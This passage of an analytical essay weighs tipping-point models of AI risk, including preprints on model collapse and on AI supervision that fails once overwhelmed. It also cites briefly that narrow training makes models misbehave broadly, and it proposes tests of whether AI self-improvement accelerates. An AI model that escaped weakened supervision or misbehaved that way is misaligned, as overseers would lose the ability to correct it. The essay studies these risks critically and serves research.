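The valley also starts at zero and moves away gradually. If the loss is x², one of the options Perrier suggests, its value there is α/3, which is tiny just past the threshold. If α is normally distributed around the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, it will be past the threshold half the time, but the loss will exceed 1 only when α exceeds 3, about one time in 740.

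Perrier also connects threshold crossings to heavy-tailed losses, where rare extreme events account for most of the total damage. In this example the losses have a heavy tail only if α already has one, so the heavy tail comes from the assumption about α. The cubic from the first section would suit the argument better, because its safe state does disappear and the system then jumps to another state some distance away.

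Perrier took no measurements and describes the model as a toy. Perrier advises finding drivers like α and keeping them well away from their thresholds. This is sensible, but following it requires knowing what α is and where its threshold lies.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models lose variety when developers train them repeatedly on text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call this model collapse. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, model it with a rule that updates the probability P(s) of each word s in a vocabulary of N words:

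$$P_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\beta)\,\frac{P(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'} P(s')^{\alpha}} + \frac{\beta}{N}$$

The state variable is the diversity of the output, measured by its entropy. The two drivers are α, the strength of feedback, and β, the share of fresh material. When α is above 1, likely words become more likely with each round of training. The rule represents fresh material as an equal mixture of all words.

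Suppose all words start out equally likely and one gets slightly ahead. Each round multiplies its lead by α(1 − β), which is a loop gain like the one for sea ice. The lead grows only if this gain exceeds 1, so the threshold is exactly α = 1/(1 − β). With β at 0.003, the threshold is 1.003. Just past it, with 50 words, the rule has a stable state in which one word makes up 82% of the output. The output is then about as varied as a choice among three equally likely words.

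Truong and Truong tested this on a small neural network with a 50-word vocabulary, under 92 combinations of the two drivers. The network did collapse, and the gap in diversity between its two states was about 7% larger than the predicted minimum. The threshold was about 15% higher than the formula predicts. They attribute this discrepancy to the network's small size and add a correction proportional to 1/N, but they fitted the size of the correction to the same result. If the same constant holds, the threshold for a network with a 500-word vocabulary should be only 1.5% higher than the formula predicts. Testing that would be a good check, because the correction has not been fitted to a network of that size.

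Two of their main conclusions don't follow from the rule. The collapse is reversible, although they call it irreversible. If α is 1 or less, the rule no longer favours likely words, and the fresh material restores diversity from any starting point. Lowering α from 1.003 to 1 is therefore enough to undo the collapse, though halving the difference takes more than 200 rounds. At α = 0.9, most of the diversity returns within about 30 rounds. There is hysteresis, but both states exist only in a very narrow range of α. In the small network, they observed both states only between 97% and 100% of the threshold.

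They also say that diversity statistics give no warning before the collapse, because recovery does not slow down before a sudden transition. But in the cubic model, the state jumps and recovery does slow down beforehand. Their own rule behaves the same way. A small lead takes about 7 rounds to halve at a gain of 0.9, and 69 at a gain of 0.99. Entropy barely changes when all words are nearly equally likely, so someone who watches only entropy might miss the slowdown. Tracking the probabilities of individual words would show it.

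A larger problem is that every word is equally likely in this model's healthy state, and a language model like that would produce gibberish. People want to preserve the variety in real language, which is very uneven, and the rule contains no information about it. The threshold may be right for how quickly small differences grow but still be a poor description of what a real model loses.

Truong and Truong extend the rule to economies, where α stands for the advantage of doing what others do and β for the arrival of new firms and policies. They concede that they chose the values of α and β to match an existing ranking of economies, so the match does not test the rule.

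### Supervision that wears out

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, argue that making an AI system more capable doesn't make it easier to control. Their model has two state variables, the system's capability and the strength of the "gate", meaning the supervision that determines what the system may do.

Capability has a threshold at a gain of 1, much like the loop gain. It settles at zero below the threshold and at a positive level above it. In one of the equations, that level is about 0.18 for a gain of 1.1 and 0.58 for a gain of 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability therefore rises gradually past the threshold, and it would fall back along the same path if the gain decreased.

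The gate can collapse. Li and Lu measure supervision by how many kinds of behaviour it can tell apart, and compare this with how many the system shows. They count in bits, so 10 bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 kinds. Investment in staff and tools adds to supervision, while staff turnover and outdated standards wear it down. If supervision falls below what the system requires, a further loss sets in, because overwhelmed supervisors also become worse at their job. With the extra loss switching on sharply, the model is:

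$$\frac{dV}{dt} = u - \mu V - \gamma V \quad (\text{the last term applies only when } V \text{ is too low})$$

Here V is the capacity of supervision, u the investment, μ the normal rate of decay and γ the extra rate of decay once supervision has failed. Suppose the system requires 10 bits, and μ and γ are both 0.1 a year. An investment of just over 1 bit a year sustains good supervision, but restoring it after a failure takes more than 2 bits a year. With an investment of 1.5 bits a year, supervision settles at 15 bits if it starts above 10, and at 7.5 if it starts below.

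This is a complete tipping mechanism, with a named feedback, two stable states and hysteresis, and all of it depends on the extra loss, γ. As evidence for that loss, Li and Lu cite the finding that narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, but that finding is about AI models, not the people or tools supervising them.

Their other main result is that the supervision a system needs, measured in bits, has a ceiling that rises with the number of tasks it is permitted to do, not with its capability. A system with a million permitted tasks would need about 20 bits, only twice as many as one with a thousand. But they define capability as the share of permitted tasks a system can do, which can't exceed 100%, so the ceiling follows from the definition. They also acknowledge that real-world audit costs rise faster with scope than their formula predicts.

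Li and Lu are unusually open about how they could be wrong. They list 18 observations that would count against parts of the theory, including supervision that stays stable when the equations predict it must fail. One of these tests is inconclusive, however. If supervision collapsed without hysteresis, the extra loss could either not exist or be too weak, and the second explanation would be compatible with the theory.

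Li and Lu say that nobody has verified their claims on a real system, but they offer some indirect evidence about the review gate. In two trials of scientific peer review, a single reviewer found between 21% and 30% of the errors. Catching 95% would then take 8 to 13 independent reviewers, whereas four large open-source software projects average about 1.3 per change. By Li and Lu's estimate, all four projects are far past the threshold, where review should collapse. Yet these projects have released widely used software for years. Either their review has failed in a way that nobody has measured, or the ratio of reviewers needed to reviewers present is a poor stand-in for the quantity in the equations. The estimate also leaves out automated tests, which catch errors too.

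On the capability side, Li and Lu argue that measurement is impossible in principle. They count only systems that judge for themselves what a correct answer is, and every known self-improving system relies on some outside standard, such as the rules of a game. This condition is too strict for questions about risk, because a loop that uses outside tests to check its answers could still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a loop gain for AI research without requiring it.

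Their most practical advice is that supervision should be independent of the system it supervises. They cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose safety interlock failed after the manufacturer moved it into the machine's own software. The advice is sound engineering whether or not supervision has a tipping point.

### Comparison with the 1970s

| Preprint | State variable | Driver | What the researchers measured | A prediction that could fail |
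|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrier | An unspecified attribute of an AI system | Left open | Nothing | None until someone names the driver |
| Truong and Truong | Diversity of output | Strength of feedback, share of fresh material | A small network built for the purpose | Where the threshold lies in a larger network |
| Li and Lu | Capability, capacity of supervision | Gain of the capability loop, investment in supervision, range of tasks | Simulated systems, and reviewers per change in software projects | Restoring supervision costs more than maintaining it |

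Sussmann and Zahler's criticism applies most strongly to Perrier, who assumes that the safe state disappears at the threshold and that losses begin there. Zeeman could at least appeal to Thom's theorem for the shape of the jump, but Perrier uses the same shape without arguing that AI systems minimise anything.

Truong and Truong do much better on justification, because they derive their threshold from a stated training rule that anyone can examine. They also measured their state variable, the diversity of a model's output, which a computer can calculate exactly. Social modellers find such measurement hard. But it is risky to extend a result from a 50-word network to institutions, species and commercial AI models, as they do. Zeeman's followers went wrong in a similar way when they applied a theorem from geometry to politics.

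Li and Lu fall in between. Their equation for supervision is plausible and includes a feedback that produces the jump, so the model explains more than the suddenness. But they have not measured the investment, the decay or the extra loss in any organisation.

### What an untested model is good for

A model without data can still show that a mechanism is coherent. It isn't obvious that supervision could have two stable states at the same budget. Li and Lu's equation shows that a single feedback is enough to produce them, but not that the feedback exists.

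Overload can make supervisors miss more errors in two ways. They may have less time for each case, and recover as soon as the workload falls. Or they may lose skill as a group, because experienced people leave and nobody trains their successors. The model has a second stable state only if the damage lasts, as in the second case. A company could measure this by planting known faults in the work its reviewers check and comparing the share they find before and after a busy period. If reviewers returned to their earlier rate as soon as the workload eased, there would be little reason to expect a tipping point.

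Equations are also easier to correct than descriptions. A reader can solve for the valleys of Perrier's landscape and find that it lacks a safe state, or set α to 1 in Truong and Truong's rule to check whether collapse is irreversible. The errors would have been harder to find if they had written only that AI risk "jumps" or that collapse is "permanent".

Exact numbers can make a model look better supported than it is. Truong and Truong give the size of the collapse as 0.698 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure applies to a 50-word vocabulary with 0.3% fresh material, so a company that trains a model on its own output would need to measure its own loss of diversity.

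## How a tipping claim about AI could be tested

Economists have census figures for tens of thousands of American neighbourhoods over several decades, and they still disagree about whether white flight had a threshold. Nobody has comparable data on how societies respond to AI. The neighbourhood research shows how hard it is to test for a social tipping point, but a test on AI could reuse some of its methods.

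### Whether white flight had a threshold

Schelling's model shows how white residents could abandon a neighbourhood in the way Grodzins described even if most of them were fairly tolerant. In the model, each white household leaves if the neighbourhood's white share falls below the lowest that household will accept.

Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, gives an example in which the minimum white share that white families will accept in their neighbourhood follows a normal curve with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points. He assumes that white families get the first offer of every home. In a neighbourhood that is 80% white, only 69% of them would accept, so the white share drops to 69%. It then falls to 28%, and then almost to zero. In a neighbourhood that starts at 90% white, the share rises to about 99%. The threshold is at 86%, although the typical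 white family would accept 75%.

The outcome of crossing a threshold depends on how preferences vary. If a third of white households insist on a white share of at least 30%, a third on 60% and a third on 90%, a neighbourhood that drops just below 90% white falls to two thirds and stays there. Finding a threshold therefore doesn't show that crossing it leads to collapse.

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for the threshold in data from 1970 to 2000. Their state variable is the minority share, and their driver is minority families' demand for homes relative to white families'. In their model, as in the cubic one, the stable mixed state disappears at the threshold, and returning demand to its earlier level usually doesn't bring that state back.

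They studied census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 metropolitan areas. For each tract they measured the change in the white population over a decade, as a percentage of the tract's initial population. If there is a threshold, growth in the white population should drop sharply just past it. But nobody knew where the threshold was, and anyone who searches noisy data for the biggest drop will find one. So they looked for the threshold in a random two thirds of each city's tracts, then measured the drop at that point in the remaining third.

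The thresholds averaged about 12% minority in the 1970s and 14% in the 1990s. Growth in the white population was about 12 points lower just past the threshold in the 1970s, 14 points lower in the 1980s and 7 points lower in the 1990s. Thresholds were also higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant views, which is good evidence for the model because the search used no data on attitudes. However, Card and colleagues also counted a steep slope as tipping, since thresholds that vary within a city would blur a sharp drop. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because a steep slope can also arise without a threshold.

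### The same data without a threshold

Easterly used the same census data and found almost no tipping. He fitted a single smooth curve relating a neighbourhood's white share in 1970 to the change in that share by 2000. In Schelling's model, neighbourhoods with a white share above the threshold should become whiter, but the curve predicted a falling white share in every mostly white neighbourhood. When he let the height of the curve differ among 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a threshold.

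The two studies partly tested different predictions. Easterly argues that a sharp local drop is necessary for Schelling's model but not sufficient, because the model also predicts where neighbourhoods end up. In a follow-up paper, Card and his co-authors concluded that tipping is one-sided. Neighbourhoods below the threshold attract both white and minority residents, so they needn't become whiter. The non-white population in Easterly's data also nearly tripled while the white population grew by 15%, which would lower the white share in most places even without white flight. His result counts against Schelling's original model more than against thresholds in general.

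A later reanalysis casts more doubt on the threshold. *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) analyses suburbs separately from city neighbourhoods, because the measure used by Card and colleagues combines people leaving with people arriving. Suppose one suburb of 1,000 people gains 600 white newcomers, while a suburb with a slightly higher minority share gains none. The measure drops by 60 percentage points from the first suburb to the second, although nobody has left either one. Davis and colleagues found that white people moving into outlying areas caused most of the suburban effect in the first two decades.

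They also found no clear drop in those decades in city neighbourhoods far from existing minority areas, where a model of a single neighbourhood should fit best. The size of the drop was a poor guide to where white residents were leaving. Near minority areas, where change was most drastic, the drop averaged only about 5%. In the 1970s, the drop there was half as large as in the suburbs, yet tracts there were over six times as likely to see white exit of 25 points or more.

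The conclusion also depends on choices in the analysis. In a 2024 draft, Davis and colleagues reported that the drops became "precisely-measured zeros" when they used newer methods and left out tracts that had grown by more than 60%. In the 2025 version, they accept modest effects near minority areas.

Even a real threshold may change over time. Blair (2017), in *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points*, estimated that the average tract's threshold rose from 15% in 1970 to 42% in 2010. Blair (2023), in *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, found that differences in the threshold between cities at first depended more on white residents' racial attitudes, and later more on where else they could live.

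Ecologists have better opportunities to experiment, but they also find thresholds hard to detect. Kopp and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hillebrand and others, whose title states its result: *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. Individual lakes or reefs may still have thresholds, because if a hundred lakes each tip at a different level of pollution, their average condition will decline smoothly. Still, a threshold is a poor default assumption, and anyone who claims one for AI should expect to have to show it.

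### A test for tipping that has already happened

The neighbourhood studies looked for a threshold. Börner and Dijkstra instead test whether a tipping event occurred, which doesn't require knowing where the threshold is. They start from a null model in which the observed quantity x responds in proportion to the driver F, with some delay:

$$m\frac{dx}{dt} = -(x - x^*) + \beta F(t)$$

Here x* is the level at which the quantity rests when F is zero, β is how strongly it responds to the driver, and m is its inertia. If the driver changes to a new value and stays there, x closes about 63% of the remaining gap in each period of length m. An analyst fits the three constants to the data and then checks how far the quantity differs from the model's prediction.

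A change must meet two criteria to count as tipping. First, the null model must fit the data before the change and keep failing afterwards, while the same kind of model with a new resting level fits the later period. The new behaviour must also last at least as long as the change itself. Second, a self-amplifying feedback must explain how large the departure was and how fast it grew.

Tipping requires both feedback and a lasting shift. In one of their simulations, the driver passes the threshold briefly and then retreats. Feedback enlarges the response for a while, but the quantity returns to what the null model predicts, so they don't count it as tipping. A lasting shift without feedback doesn't count either. For example, if an insurer's output fell permanently because a new law banned half of its products, that would not be a tipping event.

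Their test works only in hindsight. If a society took ten years to collapse, analysts would have to wait at least another ten to confirm that it had tipped. The result also depends on the null model, as the misclassified simulations of the Atlantic current showed. And the test needs a fairly calm period before the change, when the response is roughly proportional to the driver. AI use has grown so quickly that many organisations may never have had such a period. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how the definition applies to systems that adapt, including those that combine people and technology, as organisations that use AI do.

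### Interrupting the AI

A more useful test for AI would measure lost resilience before anything collapses. One way is to watch how organisations recover when their AI stops working, because of an outage, a ban or a supplier withdrawing a model. The example below is about insurance companies and uses invented numbers.

The state variable is the number of claims that an insurer settles correctly each week. Researchers would fix the rule for "correctly" in advance and check a random sample of claims against it, because the choice of score can create or hide a jump. The driver is the share of claims that AI settles without a person assessing them. The shocks have to come from outside the company, because if an insurer's AI fails due to chaos in its own systems, that chaos may also cause the slow recovery.

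When the AI stops, output drops, then recovers as staff work overtime, relearn old tasks or install another model. If resilience is falling, insurers that delegate more should take longer to recover. But they would also take longer in the null model, because they lose more output. Suppose every insurer regains half of its remaining lost output each week. After an outage that stops all the AI work, an insurer that had delegated 20% of its claims is within 5 percentage points of normal output after two weeks. One that had delegated 60% takes 3.6 weeks to get that close, although it recovers at the same rate. The researchers should therefore measure the half-life, the time it takes to regain half of the lost output, and compare outages of similar size.

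The table shows the half-life after a small outage, such as a fault that affects one type of claim, according to three accounts.

| Share of claims delegated | Recovery speed doesn't change | Skills fade steadily | Threshold at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 weeks | 1.0 weeks | 1.0 weeks |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 65% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 4.0 | No recovery |

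The skill-fading account predicts that recovery speed is proportional to the share of claims that people still handle. The threshold account predicts that it falls with the square root of the distance between delegation and 70%, as it does close to the threshold in the cubic model. Slower recovery would be worth knowing about and would be enough to reject the first account. But the skill-fading and threshold accounts make nearly identical predictions until delegation reaches 60%, so measurements before then could show lost resilience without showing whether a threshold lies ahead.

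The number of outages needed also falls quickly as delegation nears the threshold. Suppose about two thirds of the measured half-lives fall between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical value. Even if the researchers knew exactly what steady fading predicts, they would need about 160 outages at 60% delegation for a good chance of telling the two accounts apart. At 65% they would need only about 20, but insurers would already be close to the threshold.

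Large outages help to distinguish the accounts earlier, because only an insurer with a threshold would at first recover more slowly from a deep loss than from a shallow one. The cubic model behaves this way. A complete outage could even tip an insurer that had delegated less than 70%.

The neighbourhood studies suggest two safeguards. The researchers should search for the threshold in two thirds of the insurers and test it in the rest. They should also compare each insurer with itself at different times, because the insurers that delegate most may be young companies that never had many experienced staff. Pooling them with older insurers would repeat the mistake of pooling suburbs with city neighbourhoods.

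Finally, people who make a tipping claim need to identify a feedback. One candidate is that overworked staff resign, which leaves more work for those who remain. If every ten resignations cause four more, the loop gain is 0.4, so the feedback would make an outage worse but couldn't sustain a collapse. Exit interviews and payroll records could give a rough estimate of the gain.

### What real interruptions can measure

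AI services have already been interrupted, as in spring 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT and OpenAI cut off users there for about four weeks. Because the ban was sudden and limited to one country, researchers can compare the daily output of Italian workers with that of similar workers in countries where the service stayed on, before, during and after the ban. The difference between the groups estimates how much the ban reduced output and how quickly people adjusted.

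But the ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few organisations could have delegated much work to it, so it could provide evidence about the top of the table but not about the rows near the bottom. Some people may also have reached the service through another country's network or switched to a different tool. Switching affects the interpretation because an insurer that installs a replacement model in a day has shown that it can change suppliers, not that its staff can still do the work.

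The endoscopist study described earlier measured how far skill had dropped, but a test of resilience would also have to measure how quickly skill recovered.

Companies could also run planned interruptions. An insurer with 40 offices could switch off its AI for a week in 20 of them, chosen at random, and repeat this every six months as it delegates more work to AI. Random selection makes it unlikely that any difference between the two groups reflects how the offices were already run. The drawback is that each drill gives staff practice. Offices may recover well from a fifth drill because they have had four before, and their results would then be weak evidence about insurers that never hold drills.

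### Testing the accumulative hypothesis

Researchers could test Kasirzadeh's claim that AI harms wear down society's resilience in parts. They could repeat the interruption test in hospitals, banks and local government, and look for slower recovery as organisations delegate more to AI. If heavily automated organisations recovered as fast as the others for several years, that would be evidence against a loss of resilience in those sectors. Her defenders could reply that the damage is elsewhere, perhaps in public trust, but they would have to say which measure of trust they expect to recover more slowly.

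Researchers could also test whether organisations weaken one another. Davis and colleagues argue that studies of single neighbourhoods went wrong because people also care who lives nearby. Organisations are affected by their neighbours too, since an insurer in trouble can borrow staff from a competitor only if the competitor isn't also in trouble. Researchers could compare outages that hit 5% of a country's insurers with outages that hit half of them. If the half-life rose with the share affected, testing insurers one at a time would overstate the resilience of the whole industry. That result would support the concern that dependence on the same few AI models makes failures happen together.

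The claim that global society has a threshold is much harder to test. Adding up results from insurers and hospitals wouldn't locate the threshold, because the hypothesis is about how failures in different sectors combine. A simulated network of sectors could show how failures would have to combine to produce a threshold, and data from interruptions that hit several sectors at once could check some of the simulation's assumptions. But the simulation would be predicting an event that has never happened.

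### Testing whether r is above 1

Laboratories could test on a small scale which side of the intelligence-explosion threshold AI research is on. They could give AI agents a fixed number of chips and a program that trains a small language model, let them improve the program without human help, and record how long each doubling of its efficiency takes. If r is 1.2, the third doubling should take about 79% as long as the first, and if r is 0.8, it should take about 141% as long. A measurement accurate to within 20% could tell these apart, but distinguishing values much closer to 1 would require far better precision.

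If each doubling took longer than the last across several such trials, that would be evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. The evidence would be inconclusive, because small models may run out of easy improvements sooner than large ones, and the newest systems may learn to do research tasks that the agents in the trial couldn't. If the doublings got shorter, that would be a warning, but only about work that the small program can represent.

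Running the same trial at full scale, with the best models and most of a laboratory's chips, would be much more informative, but it could start the explosion it was meant to detect. A careful laboratory would begin with people doing part of the work, estimate the loop gain while it was well below 1, and decide in advance the value at which it would stop.

Börner and Dijkstra's test is of little use here because it can show that a system has tipped only after the system has settled into a new regime. Growth with r above 1 keeps accelerating until something stops it, so by the time the curve had flattened enough to apply the test, it would be too late to intervene.

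### What anyone would do differently

Kopp and colleagues propose a practical test, which is to name what someone would do if, and only if, they knew a threshold was near. The test also shows which measurements are worth paying for. Suppose that raising delegation from 60% to 80% would save the insurer 5 million dollars a year. If skills fade steadily, the effects of small outages would have a half-life of four weeks instead of two, and the insurer might reasonably accept that and set money aside for it. If there is a threshold at 70%, a brief outage could leave the insurer unable to recover, and the saving would not be worth the risk. The insurer would stop at 60% only if it believed in the threshold, but keeping some staff in practice makes sense either way.

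Kopp and colleagues add that proponents should consider the constraints on whoever has to act. An insurer that caps how much it delegates to AI may lose customers to cheaper rivals before any outage shows that the cap was justified. A regulator might therefore have to impose the cap, and it would need evidence about the whole industry.

It is harder to find an action that passes this test for society as a whole. Governments have good reasons to fight fraud, protect power grids and help displaced workers whether or not AI harms are near a threshold. A government that knew a threshold was close might also freeze further delegation to AI in the most exposed sectors, accepting losses it otherwise wouldn't. But it would have to know which sectors mattered, and nobody has estimated a threshold for any of them. The threshold in r does better, because a government that knew it was near would have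 a specific reason to limit automated research inside laboratories.

### One world that keeps changing

Easterly had data on about 41,000 neighbourhoods, and the white share of residents fell by 50 percentage points or more in nearly a tenth of them. AI and global society provide only one case, and the collapse in question hasn't happened. Treating countries as separate cases adds less evidence than it would if they were independent, because they use many of the same AI models and trade with one another.

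Hysteresis is especially hard to observe. Börner and Dijkstra point out that nobody can verify that a change would persist after its driver reverses unless the driver does reverse. A permanent ban on AI would reverse the driver, but companies rarely give up AI just to see whether they can work as they did before. Those that do may have used it least or had poor results with it. Even a ban doesn't restore the original conditions, since a company may have dismissed many of the people who used to do the work.

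The system also changes while researchers study it. If AI handles 65% of claims, those may be simple claims for broken windows this year and disputed injuries two years later, when AI can handle them. As with the neighbourhood thresholds, a figure that was right when measured may be wrong by the time anyone uses it. Publishing the figure could also change how insurers behave. If they heard that the threshold was 70%, many would stop just below it, and a later study would find few collapses. Researchers couldn't tell from that study whether the warning had worked or had been mistaken.

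These problems are less serious for claims about small, repeated interruptions than for claims about civilisation. An insurer, for example, can compare this year's recovery with last year's before much else has changed.

### Acting without a test

Some people would reply that a risk this large justifies action before anyone can test it. If the only conclusive test of a global tipping point is to cross it, anyone who waits for proof will act too late. This is a serious argument, because people can have good reasons to prevent a nuclear war without having seen one.

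Kopp and colleagues think governments should consider how they would respond to climate outcomes with high stakes and unknown odds, whether or not those outcomes fit a definition of a tipping point. The same reasoning supports preparing for a society badly damaged by AI. It doesn't support any particular claim about a threshold, because the case for preparing rests on how bad the outcome would be. If a precaution costs 1 unit and the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the precaution is worth taking if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A tipping point would affect how that chance rises as harms build up, but the calculation doesn't require one.

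Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an event that has never happened. If the imagined loss is large enough, the same reasoning could justify almost any action, including contradictory ones. One person could use it to argue for halting AI research, and another to argue for speeding it up in case AI is needed to stop a pandemic.

People should therefore ask for more evidence before adopting more burdensome precautions. Outage drills, backup suppliers and a minimum number of staff who can do the work by hand are cheap and help in ordinary breakdowns as well as catastrophic ones, so companies could adopt them now. Requiring an industry to keep its delegation below 60% would cost much more, and a regulator could use the interruption test to judge whether that is worthwhile. A permanent worldwide limit on AI would give up benefits that may include new medicines,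 and an untested threshold is too weak a reason for it by itself. A temporary pause is easier to justify, particularly if researchers used the time to run the small trials on r and the interruption tests, because it could end or continue depending on the results.
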